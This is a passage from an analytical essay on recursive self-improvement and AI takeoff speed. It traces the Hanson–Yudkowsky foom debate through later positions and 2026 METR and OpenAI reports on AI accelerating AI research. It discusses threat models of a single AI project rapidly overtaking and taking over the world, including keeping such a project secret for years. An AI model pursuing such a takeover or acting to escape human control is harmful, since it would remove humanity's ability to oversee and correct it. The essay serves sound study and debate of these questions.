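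The size of the outside world also limits how much a company can gain by improving itself. If a company makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own productivity speeds up that progress by just 0.5%. Yudkowsky imagined a 50% boost that leads to another of 10% and then one of 1%. Together these make a team about 1.7 times as productive, which is no match for a world with a thousand times as many brains. An UberTool that was itself a mind could be different, because it might take over more and more of the outsiders' work.

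This explains Engelbart's failure well, but it also applies to a young seed AI. As long as human researchers elsewhere produce most of the ideas it depends on, its private improvements will barely speed up its progress. It can get far ahead of rival projects only after it has automated most of AI research, and by then they may be close to doing the same.

Much therefore depended on how easily ideas spread between competitors, and Hanson thought they spread easily. Farming spread about as much because neighbours copied farmers as because farmers took over new land. Chimpanzees could not copy humans in that way, which helped humans win so completely. He thought ideas spread even more easily in the modern economy, where employees carry secrets from one firm to the next. Yudkowsky replied that AI projects were more like separate species, since each tended to write its own code and use little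 of what the others had built. He also pointed out that the US National Security Agency manages to keep its secrets.

Hanson did allow one case in which a single team might leap ahead. A brain emulation doesn't work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as a person. If computers were already cheap when a team first got an emulation to run, that team could make a great many copies at once. He thought this fairly unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive then. He and Yudkowsky agreed that a faster jump from below human ability to above it would be more likely to stay local, if everything else moved at the same pace.

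### Architecture or content

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. Hanson said that part of their dispute was about whether a mind is powerful because of its architecture or because of its content, the many particular things it knows and can do. In his view, for an AI in a basement to overtake the world, its builders would have to find a few insights into architecture that were worth more than everything the world already knew. Fast chips and rewritable code would not be enough, since every competing team would have those too.

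Yudkowsky's best evidence was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzee brains have almost all the same areas as ours, and the two lines separated only about five million years ago, which he thought was too little time for major changes in brain design. Yet chimpanzees cannot do science at all, and humans have completely outcompeted them. He inferred that a small change in architecture can make an enormous difference in ability. From what researchers already understood about the mind, he guessed that they needed about ten more big insights to build a mind, and certainly not a thousand.

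Hanson attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture. Humans had language, so each generation could pass on what it learned and the next could add to it. Chimpanzees have some culture, but he argued that culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough to support it, after which a species can advance quickly without a large change in its brain. He added that chimpanzees are useless even for simple jobs that seem well within their intelligence because, like most animals, they will not take orders.

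Hanson's strongest reason for doubting a foom came from research on innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Intelligence covers practically every mental task, so he expected it to need more of these improvements than anything else. He compared a mind to New York. A planner could easily think of a better layout for the streets and subways, but few people would move to a well-designed new city in the desert, because New York's value comes from everything already there.

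Lenat, EURISKO's author, had concluded that the program stopped improving because it knew too little, and went on to build Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts. Hanson admired Cyc. Yudkowsky thought that almost everything in it was fake knowledge, and suggested replacing each English word in the database with a meaningless label to see what the program could still do. Hanson replied that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation. But he conceded in 2011 that Cyc still did not learn fast, and said it might have too little content or the wrong kind. Yudkowsky objected that this explanation became less plausible with every year that Cyc failed to take off.

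Neither side's evidence can show what a change in mental architecture would do by itself. The rise of humans is a single event that either a better brain or a build-up of culture could explain. Hanson's studies of innovation cover thousands of cases, but people with the same basic kind of brain produced all of them.

### A week or two years?

In *What Core Argument?*, posted on 10 December 2008, Hanson wrote that he understood Yudkowsky to claim that a single AI would go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world "within roughly a week". He estimated that its capability would grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, or "sixty doublings". (Twenty orders of magnitude are about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours for a week.) By capability he meant total capacity to get things done, something like economic output. All humans together had about ten orders of magnitude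 more of this capacity than one human, and the AI would start far below one human. He wrote that most AI researchers and growth economists would not expect anything like this.

Yudkowsky replied that an improvement of twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected programmers to spend some years pushing the AI to a critical point. From there it might improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it reached nanotechnology, and by more afterwards. The next day he added that his core argument would still hold if the foom took two years instead of a week.

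This was a noticeable shift from 1 December, when Yudkowsky had defined "fast" as weeks or hours, as opposed to years or decades. The longer period makes the claim easier to believe, but also makes it depend more on secrecy. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of".

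Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at Jane Street on 29 June 2011. Yudkowsky argued for, and Hanson against, the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs. The motion did not include a timetable. The audience favoured it by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and rejected it by 33 to 32 afterwards, with 20 fewer people taking a position. When the moderator remarked on how many were now undecided, Hanson told them, "Good. You should be undecided." He wrote that people could probably learn little about him from his win, since contrarians usually win such debates.

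## How has the idea held up?

In 2007, the year LOGI appeared in print, the American researcher J. Storrs Hall examined whether any program could improve itself without limit. Many AI researchers called this hope the "bootstrap fallacy", because the learning programs they had built kept stalling at a disappointingly low level. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) accepted that the experiments so far supported them, but did not think this ruled out unlimited self-improvement for every possible program.

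He took the arguments against the idea seriously. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build a chimp-level AI however long they work on it, and people may have a similar limit. A learning system also needs a bias, meaning built-in assumptions about what it is likely to find. A stronger bias makes it learn faster but narrows what it can learn.

On the other side, Hall noted that evolution builds complex things by search, as EURISKO did. If search always stalled, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. He was most persuaded by the example of the scientific community. One scientist has a limited memory and eventually dies, but the community has no obvious limit on what it can learn. Anyone who could build a machine as intelligent as a person could also build a community of them, so Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement was possible. This stretches the evidence a little,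 because scientists keep learning but their brains stay the same. In LOGI's terms, a scientific community is only weakly self-improving.

Hall thought any takeoff would be slower than people had imagined, because it would first require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", since automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. Yudkowsky's expectation that programming would come early has held up better.

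The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He contrasted a seed AI with the "child machine" that Alan Turing had proposed in 1950, which people would educate as they would a child. The child machine would keep largely the same architecture as it learned, whereas a seed AI could improve its own.

A year later, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy still knew of no working program that improved itself recursively. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), he collected reasons why there might never be one. Some, such as the physical limits on computation, are remote, but others would matter sooner. Small errors that do no visible harm could build up from one version to the next. A system's complexity might also grow faster than its ability to understand itself. And the system would have to tell whether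 a new version was better, which is hard when one version wins at chess and the other at poker, and harder still when the new version is more intelligent than whoever writes the test.

Yampolskiy also sketched a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve it, which is a contradiction. But the same reasoning would imply that nobody can learn to read, since anyone who learned must already have been able to read. In practice, the difficulty of testing has been a bigger problem.

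### AlphaGo Zero

Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, changed the argument. In October 2017, Google's DeepMind laboratory presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying any human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, and became the strongest version of AlphaGo yet. It was also simpler than earlier versions, using one neural network instead of two.

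Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. Hanson had expected progress to come from accumulated knowledge and from specialised components made by many firms. AlphaGo Zero was built by a single laboratory, used none of the Go knowledge humans had accumulated over centuries, and played better as a result. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that the contest was no longer interesting. None of this had required self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted losing money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, and wrote that "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

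Hanson replied that he had never doubted rapid progress in narrow fields, only that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of the simple, general tools that had long beaten people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Most real software, he argued, solves problems through complicated combinations of such tools, in which the mass of detail matters more than the architecture. He thought the best evidence would come from systems that were both powerful and broad. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists other evidence that might change his mind, including examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance and, in particular, evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

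This is a reasonable answer about Go, which has exact rules, so a program can generate all the practice it needs without dealing with the outside world. But the broad systems that Hanson asked for have since arrived. A single language model can now write software, translate and prove theorems, which is hard to reconcile with his expectation that each field would need its own collection of parts. On the other hand, language models get much of this ability from training on an enormous quantity of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense.

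AlphaGo Zero also weakened Yudkowsky's case for the design in LOGI, though it supported his expectation that AI would improve quickly. He had mocked the search for a single principle behind intelligence, yet DeepMind's program improved as its designers removed parts.

### What Yudkowsky's side gave up

In September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on notes by Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who funds AI safety work. He wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalised "much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had defended to Hanson. He now separated two claims. The first was that a capable enough AI could get itself the rest of the way to superintelligence. He was confident of this for an AI well above the mathematician John von Neumann's level, and thought the threshold might be below human ability. The second was that AI might first get much better just from developers giving it more computing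 power and training. He didn't claim to know how fast this would happen, or whether it would get an AI past the threshold.

The revised position fits the facts better but is harder to test, because it no longer depends on a particular way of building the AI.

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further the next year. In the essay *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, he and his colleague Rob Bensinger argued that critics had misunderstood why the institute talked so much about the idea. They wrote that the important conclusion had always been that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly improve until it left humans far behind, not "expect seed AI". Around 2008, many people denied this or thought that AI would have no unusual effect on growth, and recursive self-improvement was a simple argument against them.

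They conceded that the institute had been slow to see how far deep learning might go. In 2003 neither deep learning nor anything else worked very well. It seemed that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, and that anyone who understood it could write a small, clean AI that would then improve itself. Instead, people produced a great deal of intelligence by brute force while understanding little of it. Even in January 2015, Soares put the chance that deep learning would go all the way to general AI at only 10% to 40%.

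One reader objected that the essay misrepresented history, since the institute had planned to build a seed AI. The reader is right, as Yudkowsky's 2001 milestones show. Soares and Bensinger are more convincing when they say that the argument for rapid improvement can hold without the seed AI design. But if an AI doesn't start with code it can understand, something else has to explain why its improvement would be sudden.

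Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pressed Soares on this in the comments. Improving AI is one of many jobs people do, and Christiano saw no reason AI should become superhuman at it long before other things. He guessed that AI would overtake people at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it overtook them at AI research. He therefore expected AI to speed up research over years, in large laboratories, with improvements spreading between companies much as they do now.

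Soares answered that recursive self-improvement was not the crux for him. Humans had crossed some threshold that chimpanzees had not, and he expected AI to cross similar thresholds. He guessed that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes confused such thresholds with the one for self-improvement, and he apologised. He added that self-improvement would be easier to start in a clean mind than in a huge, opaque model, so it might not matter until after the most dangerous period.

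### Gradual progress without emulations

Hanson's forecast has also held up poorly. He expected brain emulations to come first, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point in 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, and thought it made Hanson's position less relevant than in 2008. By then, Christiano had become the main defender of gradual progress.

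Christiano argued for a slower takeoff without relying on emulations. He reasoned that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and will already speed up research somewhat. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, though he gave a faster takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month, or even an hour, and pointed again to chain reactions, where a tiny change in k transforms the result. He argued that humans had taken only about 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms, to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI.

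Alexander sided mostly with Christiano. He understood Christiano to think that the feedback loop had already started with Codex, OpenAI's program for helping people write code. Alexander himself doubted that an AI must be able to do all of AI research before it can do any, since interns often do much of the work in a laboratory that still needs its professor. If Codex counts as mediocre, the mediocre stage has now lasted more than four years. Yudkowsky could reply that Codex was too weak to count, but that would make his prediction of a short gap hard to check until the gap is over.

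The idea of a small project overtaking the world still has defenders. In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom* that a small team might yet build a "brain in a box in a basement". He expects this to come from a new kind of AI that learns more like the human brain, rather than from language models. He takes the brain as proof that a fairly simple learning method can go on to invent science and technology. Once researchers have such a method working at all, he thinks, they will need little further research to reach superintelligence. The record of language models can't settle whether he is right, because his prediction is about a method that nobody has found.

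### AI doing AI research in 2026

Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, until late 2026, most of what outsiders knew about AI's part in its own development came from the AI companies themselves. That autumn Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, unusual access. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff studied internal data on test results, computing and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

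METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks has been about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, based on an index combining many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other choices in the analysis produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

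METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. Readers can't fully check these judgements because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster.

Even an exact figure would not show whether the process is self-reinforcing. AI assistance could provide a single large gain, like a better compiler. If the process is self-reinforcing, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, and comparing only two periods can't show that. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's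 early warning threshold.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028. On 18 November, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, on how much coding agents were speeding up its research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

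Results varied widely around the average. Udinmwen also reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex jobs in inference coding, or writing the software that runs a trained model. That software is probably the closest thing a modern AI has to the code that a seed AI was supposed to rewrite. Yudkowsky had expected a young AI to start by making many small optimizations to code like this.

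### How close is this to a seed AI?

AI now does much of the work of building better AI, which can then do more of that work. Yudkowsky described this loop, but present-day models differ from a seed AI, which would improve code that its programmers had written and that it could read. A present-day model's abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers adjusted by training, and neither the model nor its developers can read those numbers as a program. Its agents write training code, run experiments and check results, and this work usually produces a new model instead of rewriting the old one.

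Yampolskiy called this indirect recursive improvement, in which people and AI build the next system together. In the direct kind, the system makes all the changes itself. He hesitated to call the indirect kind self-improvement, since the human scientists do not get any smarter. That objection weakens as the AI's share of the work grows, because the AI does improve.

The setting is also much closer to the one Hanson and Christiano expected. Large companies are doing the work, running many agents at once with vast amounts of computing power. According to Udinmwen, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. At least two companies report a similar speed-up, so neither has the advantage to itself. An obscure project with one clever program would have trouble competing with these companies unless it found something like Byrnes's new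 method.

Neither METR nor OpenAI uses LOGI's scales, so placing their findings on them requires inference. On the scale for the AI's share of the work, the findings seem to fit the third stage best, where the AI does a significant part but the programmers' creativity drives progress. OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. METR's numbers also fit this stage. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's extra help supplies roughly 40% of current progress. On some routine jobs, such as watching training runs, agents may already be at the fourth stage, where the AI makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers.

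The scale for understanding code gives a less favorable result. Its fourth stage requires an AI to understand how its code produces its intelligence, and no one yet understands this for a large trained network. Yudkowsky assumed that an AI would need this understanding to do the deeper work of improving itself, but in 2026 AI is speeding up AI research without it.

### Data and computing power

More automation need not speed up progress by the same amount. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI makes this part instantaneous. The whole project still takes half as long as before, because the researchers have to wait for training runs and decide what to try next. OpenAI similarly warned that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that the overall pace probably wouldn't keep up with the company's figures for code and experiments. Lorica reported that METR, by contrast,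 found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Computing power is one possible limit on the pace of AI progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, uses METR's measure of the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. This length had begun to grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A company could increase its spending on reinforcement learning many times over while that share was small, but once the share is large, this spending can grow only about as fast as the total. METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace by October 2026 does not show such a slowdown, though it rests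 on a different measure.

Data may be a harder constraint if AI needs more than human writing to get well beyond the human level. AlphaGo Zero could make its own training data because the rules of Go always identify the winner. Programming and mathematics are partly like this, since a computer can run a test or check a proof. But a computer can't check the choice of a research direction in this way, and a bad choice may look good for months. This is Yampolskiy's testing problem, and it limits what we can conclude from the 2026 figures, since METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks.
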